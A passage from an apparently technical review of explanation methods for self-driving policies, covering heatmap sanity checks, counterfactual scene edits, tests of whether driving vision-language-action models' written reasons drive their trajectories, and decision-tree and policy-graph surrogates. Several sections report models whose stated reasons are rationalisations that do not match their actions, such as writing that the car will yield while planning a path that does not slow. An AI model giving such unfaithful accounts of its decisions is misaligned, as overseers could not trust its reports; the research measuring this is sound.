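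*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this. Its experiments used images with several objects, only one of which determined the correct answer. On these images, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the modified test, so a failure may depend on the images as well as the method. This objection is relevant to driving because street scenes contain many objects.

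Researchers have since applied the tests to other kinds of network, including object detectors in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023). In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), the heatmaps of an image classifier called HiT changed greatly when its weights were randomized. Passing shows only that a heatmap depends on the weights, and the heatmap could still highlight the wrong things.

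### What people infer from heatmaps

Even a heatmap that passes these tests needs interpreting, and people tend to read more into it than it contains. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims in 11 papers that used heatmaps to explain game-playing policies trained by reinforcement learning. Forty of the claims went beyond where the policy was "focusing" and proposed an explanation of its behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

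Atrey and colleagues then tested three such claims on Atari games, using a version that let them change the game itself rather than just the pixels. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, and a "tunnel" through the wall lets the ball reach the top rows. The heatmap was bright around the tunnel, which fits the popular idea that the policy aims for it. But when they moved the tunnel sideways or mirrored the scene, the bright area did not reliably move with the tunnel, so the brightness seemed to depend on where the tunnel was on the screen.

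In the maze game Amidar, the heatmap suggested that the policy was tracking nearby enemies. But the heatmap's intensity hardly changed when the researchers moved enemies closer or further away.

The best defense of heatmaps also comes from Amidar. The on-screen score was often as bright in the heatmaps as the player's character, which is suspicious because a good player doesn't need to look at the score. The researchers altered the displayed score in four ways, such as freezing it or replacing it with random numbers, and each change affected the policy's total reward, typically because the character died early. The heatmaps had revealed a real flaw that someone watching ordinary play would probably have missed.

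But the heatmap did not show how the policy used the score. The brightness over the score changed in nearly the same way in all four versions, although the damage to play varied. Atrey and colleagues conclude that heatmaps are useful for exploring but not for explaining. That seems right to me as a rule for cars too, although the evidence comes from two simple games.

### Tests on driving networks

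In *Comprehensive Evaluation of End-to-End Driving Model Explanations for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues at Nagoya University (2024) compared three pixel-level heatmap methods with an object-level one, which masks each vehicle, lane or pedestrian in turn and scores it by how much the output changes. They used 500 two-frame clips and three networks that predict whether the car can accelerate, steer left or steer right.

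The faithfulness test masked the areas each method ranked highest and measured how similar the network's answers remained. The scores below combine results across masks covering 1% to 60% of the image. A lower score is better, because hiding the areas that mattered should change the answers.

| Network | Object-level | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN-18 | 30.94 | 32.01 | 41.10 | 44.27 |
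| LRCN-50 | 40.01 | 42.18 | 47.30 | 46.37 |
| 3D-CNN | 33.41 | 38.97 | 38.64 | 39.37 |

The object-level method performed best every time, but the test favours it because the method ranks objects by the effect of masking them, and the test also masks objects. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this overlap. Covering a car with a grey box also produces an image unlike any real road scene, so some of the change in the network's output may be a response to the box rather than to the car's absence.

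Five people with driving licences also rated how convincing the heatmaps were, from 1 to 5. Object-level heatmaps again came first, with averages between 3.52 and 4.20. Among the pixel-level methods, plain gradients got the highest rating on all three networks but the worst masking score on two of them. The differences in rating were small and there were only five raters, but the result is consistent with people being unable to judge faithfulness by eye.

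More recent work often scores explanations without changing the image. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn trained a driving network with an extra term that rewards different feature maps for responding to different regions. They measured how well the network's heatmaps overlapped with reference regions and how closely heatmap intensity tracked the steering, throttle and brake. The network also committed fewer infractions in the CARLA simulator. That is a good result for the training method, but a heatmap can overlap perfectly with a pedestrian even if the policy ignored the pedestrian.

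Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues (2026), in *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model*, propose a score that gives credit only when the predicted action and the stated reason are both correct. They accept 33 pairings of action and reason, such as "stop" with "traffic light". The score measures agreement with the dataset's labels. Their network computes the action first and feeds it into the part that produces the reason, so the reason cannot have influenced that action.

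### What a heatmap leaves out

A heatmap shows which part of an image mattered, but not which property of that part. In *STEEX* (2022), Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues give the example of a car stopped at a traffic light. A bright patch over the light does not show whether the network responded to the light being red. A bright patch over a pedestrian does not show whether the network registered a person, an obstacle or just a vertical edge. Finding out requires looking at the network's internal values, for instance with sparse autoencoders, which split them into simpler features.

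Some causes have no specific location in the image. Suppose the toy car used a camera and carried on at night at 10 m/s with an obstacle 18 m ahead. By day it would have braked. Darkness made the difference, but it covers the whole frame, so the heatmap has no particular region to highlight. Speed is not visible in a single frame either. The heatmap might be brightest over the obstacle, and an investigator could conclude that the car continued despite detecting it. That may be true, but it would not reveal the 15 m rule or what the car would do on the next street.

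### Editing the scene until the decision changes

Edited images address part of this gap by changing what is in the scene. Changing pixels directly does not work well, because a network's decision can often flip after changes too faint for a person to see. STEEX and its successor therefore search among the pictures that an image generator G can produce. Each picture has a code z, and the search minimises

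L_decision(M(G(z)), y) + λ · L_dist(z, z_q)

M is the network being explained, y is the decision the user wants to see, and z_q is the code of the original frame. The first term pushes the network's decision towards y, the second keeps the new image close to the original, and λ sets the balance between them.

STEEX divides the frame into regions such as road, cars and traffic lights, and gives each type of region its own code. It keeps the layout fixed and changes only appearance, so it can turn a red light green but cannot move a car. The user can restrict the changes to one type of region, for instance to find out how the traffic lights would have to look for the network to choose "move forward".

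*OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2022) removed the fixed layout. Its generator describes a scene as 40 blobs, each with a position, size, shape and angle, plus a code for its appearance. The distance term adds up the absolute changes across all the blobs, which favours changing only a few things. In one example, a network predicted that the car could go left, and OCTET reversed the prediction by moving the parked cars on the left closer. Moving a yellow car left also reversed it when the user allowed changes only to that car, as did adding a double line when only the road could change.

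When the toy car is 18 m from the obstacle at night, a search that changes only appearance could brighten the scene until the car brakes, while a search that changes only position could bring the obstacle within 15 m. Both answers would be correct, and the user's choice of search would determine which one appeared.

Zablocki (2025), in *Explaining vision-based driving models*, reports a user study of these edited images. The network had a hidden flaw: obstacles on both sides of the road affected its prediction of whether the car could turn right. Twenty people saw edited images and twenty saw no explanations. Those who saw the images correctly predicted the network's output on new scenes 70% of the time, compared with 52% for the other group. The flaw was noticed by 65% of those who saw the images and by nobody in the other group. Because the comparison group saw no explanations, the study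 doesn't establish that edited images work better than heatmaps.

Zablocki, who helped develop both methods, considers edited images faithful but not heatmaps. Edited images have a clear advantage in that users can easily check that the edit changes the decision. But an edit may change several things at once. One that Zablocki shows added parked cars on both sides of the road, but also brought the buildings slightly closer, dimmed the sky and brightened the dashboard, and any of these changes could have contributed to the new decision.

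A follow-up method, GIFT, is meant to separate them. It collects many edited images, uses one AI model to describe the changes in words, and uses another to propose general causes. It then adds or removes each proposed cause in further images and measures how often the decision changes. On a scale from 0 (no effect) to 100%, dense traffic in the left lane scored 47% as a cause of "cannot turn right", which pointed to the flaw.

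The networks in the STEEX and OCTET driving experiments only judged which actions were possible in a single image and did not drive. A policy that controls a car also responds to its own speed and to earlier frames. A convincing edit would have to change a sequence of frames consistently, including whatever the car's earlier actions would have altered.

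## Reasons a driving model writes before it acts

Unlike a heatmap, a sentence can state that the car is slowing because the light is red. Driving VLAs write such sentences themselves, usually just before they output a trajectory, so the trajectory may seem to follow from the words. Several research groups tested this in 2025 and 2026, mostly by changing the words and checking whether the trajectory also changed.

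### From text to trajectory

The models in these tests take an input x (camera images, the car's recent motion and any instructions), write a text c, and then produce a trajectory a. The probability of the pair is

p(a, c | x) = p(c | x) · p(a | c, x)

The last factor, p(a | c, x), depends on x as well as c, so the trajectory can still depend directly on the images and the speed. If changing c does not change that factor, the text is only a rationalisation, even though the model wrote it first.

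Designs differ in how the text reaches the trajectory. AutoVLA writes its reasoning, then action tokens, each representing a short piece of motion from a fixed list. It generates every token from all the tokens before it, so the text is part of the input to each piece of motion. Nvidia's Alpamayo models write one sentence. A second network, the action expert, then turns random noise into a smooth path in several steps, guided by the language model's internal results. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) gives the output as 64 points, one every tenth of a second. In ORION, the language model produces a planning token, which is a list of numbers, and a separate planner draws the path from this token, so the words can affect the path only by affecting the token.

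Other models, such as OmniDrive, predict a trajectory without using their written reasoning. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) warns that when text and trajectory are linked only by shared visual features, the text may explain the action after the fact.

A model's stated reason can be false even when its written decision controls its action. Suppose the toy car writes its unfaithful night-time caption about the safe distance before it acts, and ends it with "so brake". If changing "brake" to "carry on" makes the car carry on, the written decision controls the action. But the model may still have written "brake" because of the 15 m rule, in which case the safe distance is only a rationalisation. Most of the experiments below test whether the decision controls the path, and few test whether the stated reason produced the decision.

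### Editing the model's own words

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test so far in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They used 799 recorded scenes from the DriveLM dataset and 349 from Nvidia's PhysicalAI-AV. For each scene, they edited the model's written reasoning, fed it back, and had the model produce a new trajectory from the same images.

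Two of the edits remove the content. "Delete" leaves an empty text, and "filler" replaces the words with the same number of meaningless tokens. The other three change the decision. "Swap" inserts a decision from another scene. "Mistake" uses a language model to rewrite the decision to be wrong, for example by changing a nudge to the left into a nudge to the right. "Negate" uses a fixed template to change, for example, a stop for a pedestrian into a statement that the way ahead is clear.

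A model might react to any change in wording, even one that leaves the meaning alone. Manalu and colleagues therefore also paraphrased each text and subtracted the paraphrase's effect:

effect of edit = d(edit) − d(paraphrase)

Here d is the average distance between matching points on the new path and the original one. For comparison, they also measured how far each model's path moved when they blanked its cameras. The figures below are in metres.

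| Model and scenes | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
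| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

For AutoVLA and ORION, removing or blanking the text moved the path by 15.65% of the camera effect on average, and changing its meaning moved it by 3.26%. These averages count AutoVLA twice, once for each dataset, but ORION alone shows the same pattern at about half the size. Both models seem to depend on having some text in the usual place, but its meaning has little influence. Empty or meaningless text is probably unlike anything in their training data, which could disturb the path by itself.

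Alpamayo-1.5 behaves almost the opposite way. Changing the meaning of its text moved its path by 14.48% to 19.46% of the camera effect, but deleting the text moved it only 5 mm more than paraphrasing it did. So a sentence that contradicts the scene can change the path, but the model plans nearly the same path without any sentence. The sentence it usually writes apparently repeats a decision that the action expert would have reached from the images anyway.

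These averages don't clearly show how closely Alpamayo-1.5 follows its text. If the text changed from "stop" to "carry on" for a car travelling at 10 m/s, and the car followed the text fully, its path would move by about 23 m on average over 6.4 seconds, assuming it would otherwise have braked at 5 m/s². If the text changed from a half-metre nudge to the left to the same nudge to the right, the path would move by a metre at most. An average of 0.6 m could therefore mean that the car follows its text closely for nudges but hardly at all for stops. The average also measures only distance, so the path may not have moved the way the new text described.

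### Left, right and bends in the road

Manalu and colleagues also compared unedited text with the path that came with it. For every scene in which the text described an upcoming move to the left or right, they checked whether the car's path ended to the left or right of its starting direction.

| Model and scenes | Path ended on the stated side | Median gap between "left" and "right" paths |
|---|---|---|
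| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 7.06 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 0.01 m |

On this measure, the direction the Alpamayo models state matches their path no more often than chance. But a bend in the road can easily distort the result when the stated move is a small nudge. At 10 m/s a car covers 64 m in 6.4 seconds, and a gentle bend with a radius of 300 m carries it almost 7 m to one side over that distance. If the model writes "nudge left" on a right-hand bend and moves half a metre left within its lane, the path still ends far to the right, and the test counts this as a contradiction. A car that moves around a parked truck and then returns to its lane can also end up on either side. Several of the Alpamayo sentences that Manalu and colleagues quote describe nudges of this kind, whereas the 7 m gap for AutoVLA suggests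 real turns.

Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) note in *Drive the Thoughts* that a curve can look like a lane change in raw coordinates. They had people judge 150 pairs of text and trajectory from Alpamayo-1.5. A third of the texts were unreliable in themselves, usually because they described something the images did not support. The trajectory carried out the stated manoeuvre for 74 of the 100 reliable texts. That is much better than 71 of 155, although the sample includes easier statements such as "keep lane".

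Yu and colleagues then used AI models to look for the mismatches. With only the raw points of the path, the AI judges scored between 0.56 and 0.62 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. When the judges also received the path's position relative to the lane, the scores rose to between 0.65 and 0.82. The endpoint test therefore probably understates how often Alpamayo-1.5 does what it writes. A fairer test would measure how far the car moves from the centre of its lane at any point on the path. Even so, 26 mismatches in 100 reliable texts is a lot, and they matter for safety because 7 of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the other 74.

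AutoVLA scored well, but the editing test found that the meaning of its text has little influence on its path. The text and path probably agree because both depend on the driving instruction AutoVLA receives. An instruction to turn left can produce both the words "turn left" and a path to the left, so the two can agree almost every time without either one causing the other.

### Removing the object the model named

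Manalu and colleagues tested whether the text depends on the scene by erasing objects from the camera images. When a model's text gave an object, such as a stopped truck, as the reason for its plan, they removed that object, its shadow and its reflections from every camera view. The model then generated a new text and a new path. They prepared these edits for 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

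The new texts consistently stopped mentioning the removed object, which is good evidence that the models' stated reasons are not just stock phrases. But the new path did not always follow the new text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck removed, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, yet the path hardly changed.

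Manalu and colleagues do not report how often these mismatches occur. The same images could also be used to measure, more directly, how often the path stays the same after the stated reason for it disappears. If a car writes that it is slowing for a pedestrian but slows just as much without the pedestrian, the stated reason is false, even if the text describes the scene accurately.

### A benchmark that found no influence

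Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, came to a different conclusion about Alpamayo-1.5. Most of their benchmark consists of questions about which objects in a scene affect the car and what would happen if those objects changed. Across 13 models, answer accuracy had almost no correlation with trajectory accuracy. They also described 1,000 changes to the scene in words and asked for a new path. In 98.7% of cases, ORION produced practically the same path as before, which fits its weak response to edited text.

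Their test of injected reasons was much smaller and used one scene, in which the car accelerates straight through a green light. They replaced the model's text with five alternatives: a pedestrian approaching the crossing, a red light that required immediate braking, a reason to accelerate, a left turn and a right turn. They repeated the test with the images hidden, with the car's recent motion hidden, and with both hidden. Alpamayo-1.5's five paths stayed close together every time. Another driving model, OpenREAD, began to follow the text once the images were hidden.

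Several differences between the studies could explain why one found an influence and the other did not:

| | Manalu and colleagues | Chembu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes for Alpamayo-1.5 | 349, each with three random seeds | 1 |
| Source of the scenes | Nvidia's dataset, in the model's native format | nuScenes, a different dataset |
| Injected text | Edited versions of the model's own sentence | Five prescribed reasons |
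| Measurement | Metres, minus the effect of a paraphrase | Visual comparison of plotted paths |

Differences in measurement probably explain much of the disagreement. A shift of 0.6 m is easy to miss on a plot of a path tens of metres long. The choice of scene matters too, since a green light and an open road leave little doubt about what to do. Both results are compatible with a model whose written reasons shift its path slightly but rarely override the camera input.

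The result with everything hidden is harder to reconcile, because the injected text was then almost all the model had to go on and it still made no visible difference. Chembu and colleagues infer that the action expert, the part of Alpamayo-1.5 that produces the trajectory, never reads the text. Alternatively, their injected text may not have reached the action expert. Manalu and colleagues guarded against this by first feeding each model's unedited text back through the same route. VLADriveBench also edited the text, with the models driving in the CARLA simulator. As Yu and colleagues summarise it, Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning influenced its actions and ORION's did not. The evidence favours Manalu and colleagues on whether Alpamayo-1.5's text has any effect at all.

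### The decoupling hypothesis

A year earlier, in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) had proposed that written reasoning is generally a by-product of training and not a cause of the plan. They called this the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis. To test it, they trained versions of the same vision-language model on about 50,000 real driving samples, leaving out different information each time. The scores below are for three seconds of closed-loop driving in traffic that did not react to the car.

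| What the model had | Score |
|---|---|
| Images, motion and route data, written reasoning | 92.38 |
| Images, motion and route data | 92.60 |
| Motion and route data only | 92.54 |
| Images and written reasoning only | 79.19 |

Neither written reasoning nor images improved the score. The models apparently learned to continue the car's recent motion. In another test, Song and colleagues gave a model a false history by mirroring the sideways part of the car's recent path. In every output they inspected, the written reasoning was still correct for the images, for example supporting a left turn, but the planned path followed the false history to the right.

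A model without cameras can score 92.54, so the test contains few situations that require looking at the road, and probably few that require reasoning about it. The table is therefore weaker evidence about reasoning than the mirrored history, which puts the text and the path in direct conflict.

Manalu and colleagues object that comparing separately trained models cannot show whether any one model uses its text. In one test of whether a model does, Song and colleagues replaced its written decision with an incompatible one from another scene. The closed-loop score barely changed, from 92.38 to 92.17. But the score measures how good the driving is, so it can stay level even if individual paths change.

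The hypothesis fits AutoVLA and ORION quite well but is too strong for Alpamayo-1.5. A comparison with Alpamayo-R1 suggests that reinforcement learning is the reason. According to Manalu and colleagues, the two models have the same architecture, but the version of Alpamayo-R1 they tested had learned only from examples, whereas Alpamayo-1.5 also went through reinforcement learning. Swapping the decision moved the path by 0.070 m in Alpamayo-R1 and 0.475 m in Alpamayo-1.5.

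Song and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, but their models still did not use the text. They rewarded accurate plans and correctly formatted output. Alpamayo's training also rewards agreement between the text and the trajectory, which may explain the difference.

### Training the words and the action to agree

Designers of these models answer the decoupling hypothesis by arguing, reasonably, that a connection between reasoning and action has to be built and trained deliberately. *Alpamayo-R1* argues that written decisions should directly shape the trajectory, and reports that reinforcement learning improved the agreement between reasoning and action by 37%. *WorkDrive* (2026), which deals with roadworks, rewards a model when the manoeuvre it states matches the average curvature of its path. Bends could cause the same problem for this reward as for the endpoint test.

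*XCoT-VLA* (2026), from the Chinese carmaker XPeng, replaces written reasoning with two to six tokens from a fixed vocabulary, with meanings such as "slow down", "prepare for a left turn" or "hold at a red light". The part of the model that plans the path can use these tokens along with the images. On lane changes, the average sideways error after six seconds was 1.616 m without any reasoning, 0.769 m with ordinary written reasoning and 0.648 m with the tokens. The tokens' bigger advantage over written reasoning is speed. The car has 83 ms for each plan, and in the slowest case XPeng measured, the tokens took 66 ms, compared with 307 ms for a long text.

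There is some reason to expect XPeng's tokens to influence the path. During training, the planner receives the correct tokens, which XPeng derives partly from what the recorded car did next, so relying on them improves its predictions. But *XCoT-VLA* reports no test of whether swapping a token changes the path accordingly. Lower error does not prove that the tokens influence the path, because learning to predict them could improve the whole network even if the planner ignored them later.

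The reasons given in the tokens are also partly guesswork. XPeng starts from the recorded manoeuvre, uses several vision-language models to generate reasons why the driver might have done it, and keeps the reason on which their outputs agree most. The driving model therefore learns to produce plausible reasons for a human's driving. A "slow down" token may control the path, while the token meant to explain it is a rationalisation learned from these guesses.

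Rewarding agreement may also harm a model's reasoning. Alpamayo-1.5 answered 36.9% of the questions in *CausalDriveBench* correctly, while Cosmos-Reason-2, a general model from the family Nvidia used to build Alpamayo-1.5, answered 70.6% correctly. Chembu and colleagues suspect that the agreement reward ties the model's explanations to ordinary driving and discourages correct reasoning about unusual situations. OpenREAD, whose training graded its answers separately from its trajectories, scored only 2.3 percentage points below its own base model. These results compare only a few finished models, and nobody has retrained one of them with a different reward to check whether the reward is responsible.

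### Whether the connection holds in unfamiliar scenes

XPeng tested its model on general recorded drives and on lane changes, but reports no test on unfamiliar scenes. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, did test on unfamiliar scenes. They trained a second model, Pinocchio, to check each step from the images to a description of the scene, a justification, a decision and a path, and used its verdicts as a reward. They acknowledge that passing every check is necessary but not sufficient, since a model can write consistent text and still compute its path some other way.

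The driving model learned from American roads, and Foutter and colleagues tested it on about 20,000 German scenes. Its output passed all the checks in 61.4% of cases, compared with 43.4% for a version rewarded only for accurate paths. Its average path error was slightly higher, at 4.32 m against 4.17 m. Gemini, the AI model that judged these results, had also labelled Pinocchio's training data, which probably favours the new method.

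A harder test used 66 of the German scenes, with hazards such as fires, wrong-way vehicles and falling cyclists painted into them. Gemini judged whether the text and the path were each a proper response to the hazard, and whether they matched.

| Model | Text responded | Path responded | Both, in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with Pinocchio | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

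With so few scenes, 7.6% is five successes and 4.6% is three, so the last column cannot be used to rank the models. The low success rates are more informative than the differences between them. The Pinocchio-trained model planned a suitable path in 21 scenes, but in 16 of them its text did not give a matching reason. After Foutter and colleagues added a cyclist to one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 showed the opposite mismatch, writing that it would yield but planning a path that steered without slowing down.

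## Simple models fitted to a whole policy

Heatmaps, counterfactuals and written reasons each explain a single decision. Researchers describe how a policy behaves across the state space by fitting a simpler surrogate model to it, usually a decision tree. A policy graph serves a similar purpose by recording what the car tends to do in each kind of situation and which situation tends to follow.

A tree for the toy car could first test whether it is night. If so, it checks whether the obstacle is closer than 15 m; if not, it checks whether the margin, v²/10 + v − d, is above zero. These three tests reproduce the policy exactly, but only because someone has supplied the margin as a feature. An ordinary tree compares one feature at a time with a fixed number. If it has only speed and distance, it needs a staircase of thresholds to match the curved day rule, which takes about 40 tests for whole-number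 speeds from 1 to 20 m/s.

### Training a tree to copy a network

The simplest method is to let the network drive, record its states and actions, and train a decision tree on the recording. The standard CART algorithm picks the question that best separates the states where the network braked from those where it did not, then repeats this within each group.

A tree trained this way has examples only from states the network visits. If the tree brakes slightly late when it drives, it ends up closer to the obstacle than the network ever was, where it has no examples and will probably make more mistakes. According to *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), a copy that errs with probability ε in states the original visits can average up to T²ε mistakes over T steps. For ten seconds of driving at ten decisions a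 second, an error rate of 0.1% could mean ten mistakes, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not lead to further mistakes. This matters even if the tree will never drive a real car, because people may use it to predict what the network would do over several seconds.

Their solution, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects examples from the states the copy reaches:

1. The network drives, and DAgger records each state with the network's action.
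2. DAgger trains a tree on these records.
3. The tree drives, normally in a simulator. In every state it reaches, DAgger queries the network for the action it would have taken.
4. DAgger adds these states and actions to the earlier records, trains a new tree on all of them, and returns to step 3.
5. After a set number of rounds, it keeps the tree that does best in a validation test.

Step 3 requires a working copy of the network and a test environment where the tree's errors cause no harm. An investigator who has only the car's logs cannot carry out this step.

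Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, adapted DAgger to concentrate on states where a wrong action is costly. Their algorithm, VIPER, gives each state the weight

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the expected future reward if the car takes action a now and follows the network afterwards. V(s) is the expected future reward if it follows the network from the start. The weight is therefore how much expected reward the car loses by taking the worst available action for one step. Before training each tree, VIPER resamples the collected states in proportion to their weights, so states where the worst action loses more reward appear more often in the training data.

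VIPER produces much smaller trees than ordinary DAgger. Bastani and colleagues tested both on the video game Pong, using seven numbers to describe the ball and the paddle. To get a perfect score, they needed a tree of 7,967 nodes with DAgger and 769 nodes with VIPER.

If the tree is meant to explain a faulty policy, VIPER's weighting could easily make it leave out the flaw that an investigator is looking for. Suppose the toy car makes ten decisions a second. By day, at 20 m/s with 41 m to go, it can still stop, but carrying on for one more step uses up 2 m and makes a collision unavoidable. VIPER gives this state a high weight. By night, at 20 m/s with 50 m to go, the car hits the obstacle whichever action it takes now, because the 15 m rule applies again at the next step. The two actions lead to almost the same outcome, so the weight is close to zero and such states rarely appear in the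 tree's training data. This weighting is sensible when the aim is a tree that performs well, as it was for Bastani and colleagues.

### What fidelity measures

For a surrogate π̂, a policy π and N test states, the formula for fidelity is

fidelity = (1/N) · Σ 1[π̂(s) = π(s)]

The term in the sum is 1 when the two actions match and 0 when they differ. Every state counts equally, so common situations dominate the result. Suppose 2% of the toy car's logged states are at night, and someone fits a surrogate that contains only the day rule. It matches the policy in every daytime state and, say, half of the night ones.

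| States | Share of the log | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 98% | 100% |
| Night | 2% | 50% |
| All | 100% | 99% |

Reporting only the 99% would be accurate but would omit that the surrogate does no better than a coin toss at night. The agreement at night is also in the least interesting states: both rules continue when the obstacle is far away, and both brake when it is very close to a fast car. At 20 m/s, they disagree whenever the obstacle is between 15 and 60 m away, where braking would have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

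The general limit is easy to derive. Let e be the overall share of disagreement, and let q be the share of test states in some subset, such as night driving. If the surrogate disagrees with the policy in a share e_q of the subset and e_r of the rest, then

e = q · e_q + (1 − q) · e_r

Since the last term cannot be negative, e_q can be as high as e/q, up to 1. In the example, e/q is 1%/2%, or 50%, so the surrogate's error rate at night is the highest possible given its overall score. If fast night driving makes up 0.5% of the log, a surrogate with 99% fidelity could be wrong in all of those states. Fidelity places no limit on errors in situations missing from the log.

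Such gaps are common in driving data. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, left night and heavy rain out of nuPlan, a 1,282-hour dataset, because these conditions would have made their automatic labelling less accurate. A fidelity score from nuPlan therefore doesn't measure how well a surrogate matches the policy in either condition. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) presents a dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore that does include night driving, in 11.6% of its labelled frames. A surrogate with 99% fidelity across all those frames could disagree with the policy in at most 8.6% of the night frames. But Caesar and colleagues chose their scenes from drives that averaged only 16 km/h, a speed at which the toy car's night rule looks cautious.

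Fidelity also needs a baseline. If a policy brakes in 3% of logged states, a surrogate that always predicts "carry on" has 97% fidelity. A useful report would give fidelity separately for each action and important condition, and include states the analyst generated on purpose, such as fast approaches in the dark.

A simple model can agree with the original policy at almost every step and still produce a very different outcome. Bastani and colleagues construct an example with two possible copies of a policy that earns a reward of 300 over 300 steps. One copy disagrees with the original in only one step in 300 but earns nothing, because that step led to the reward. The other disagrees in all but one step in 300 and earns more than 299. The example is artificial, but driving also has moments when a single action matters this much, and a surrogate that misses only the moment of braking would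 still have excellent fidelity.

### Two results from outside driving

Decision trees that copy a network with high fidelity can have thousands of nodes. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) describes trees trained to copy networks that control simulated drones, which exchange messages and capture targets on a 20-by-20 grid. Trees trained on the raw observations reached only 78.2% fidelity. With 50 hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target, fidelity rose to 97.9%, but each drone's tree had about 1,800 internal nodes. Trees with about 4,200 internal nodes reached 98.3%.

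People cannot take in a tree of 1,800 questions at once. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people cannot work through large VIPER trees themselves, even though a computer can always list the rules behind an action. A single decision is easier to follow, since it passes through at most 15 questions in the smaller drone trees. People may therefore read a global surrogate one decision at a time, or in small pieces. Farooq and Iqbal suggest extracting parts of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to likely collisions.

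Their trees and networks disagreed in 2.1% of all states. Of these disagreements, 68% were in crowded areas and only 7% in states close to a collision, which they offer as a reason why the trees' safety results match the networks' so well. But the 7% is a share of the disagreements, not the rate of disagreement near collisions. It amounts to about 0.15% of all states. If near-collision states made up 0.5% of the total, the trees would disagree with the networks in 29% of them.

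A tree can also closely match its network state by state and still behave differently when it takes control. Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, tested this on an inverted pendulum, a simulated cart that moves to keep a pole upright. The network could apply any force within a range, but the tree could choose only from a fixed set of forces. On recorded states, the tree's force closely followed the network's. When the tree controlled the cart, it kept the pole up for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 trials, but it rapidly switched the force back and forth, while the network's control was smooth.

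The experiment is a student seminar project, and its numbers need some caution. Al-Tamari and Kadour plot the close match but don't quantify it, and they report swings of about 0.5 radians even though a trial should end at 0.209. The switching is plausible, because a tree's output jumps whenever the state crosses a threshold. A tree that copied a car's throttle and brake could also switch abruptly, and someone who watched it drive would get the wrong impression of how the network drives.

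### Policy graphs

In *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025) built a surrogate from 830 recorded drives in nuScenes, each about 20 seconds long. They first reduced every recorded state to eleven predicates, which are simple descriptions with a few possible values. Four describe the car's speed, steering, position relative to the lane and progress along it, and a fifth gives its direction at the next intersection. The other six record whether there is a stop area, crosswalk, traffic light, pedestrian, two-wheeler or other relevant object ahead. They also turned the recorded speed, acceleration and steering into named actions, such as "brake" or "turn left".

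Each distinct combination of predicate values becomes a node. The graph then comes from counting:

P(a, s′ | s) = n(s, a, s′) / n(s)

Here n(s) is the number of times the car left state s, and n(s, a, s′) is the number of times it did so by taking action a and arrived in s′. If the car left a state ten times, and on eight of those occasions braked and arrived in the same next state, the arrow for that transition gets a probability of 0.8.

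To read intentions from the graph, Montese and colleagues listed possible "desires". A desire d consists of a set of states and the actions that would fulfil it in those states. For the desire to let a pedestrian cross, the states are those where the car is moving near a crosswalk with a pedestrian ahead, and the actions are braking and stopping. Some desires are unsafe, such as ignoring a stop sign. The intention value I_d(s) is the total probability of all paths through the graph that start at s and end with d fulfilled. If a car in state s has a 60% chance of coming to an occupied crosswalk, and a 90% chance of braking once there, I_d(s) is 0.54.

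Montese and colleagues attribute an intention to the car when this value reaches 0.5. Their interpretability score, the share of the time for which they can attribute at least one intention, was 75.7%. Their reliability score, the probability that the car goes on to fulfil an attributed intention, was 92.0%.

Neither score measures fidelity, because neither compares the graph's predicted actions with the car's actions on new drives. The threshold also raises reliability, because it admits only states whose probability of fulfilment in the graph is already at least 50%. Most of the interpretability comes from "lane keeping", which a car fulfils by going straight, accelerating or braking while moving forward in its lane. The intention to let a pedestrian cross at a crosswalk was present only 1.0% of the time.

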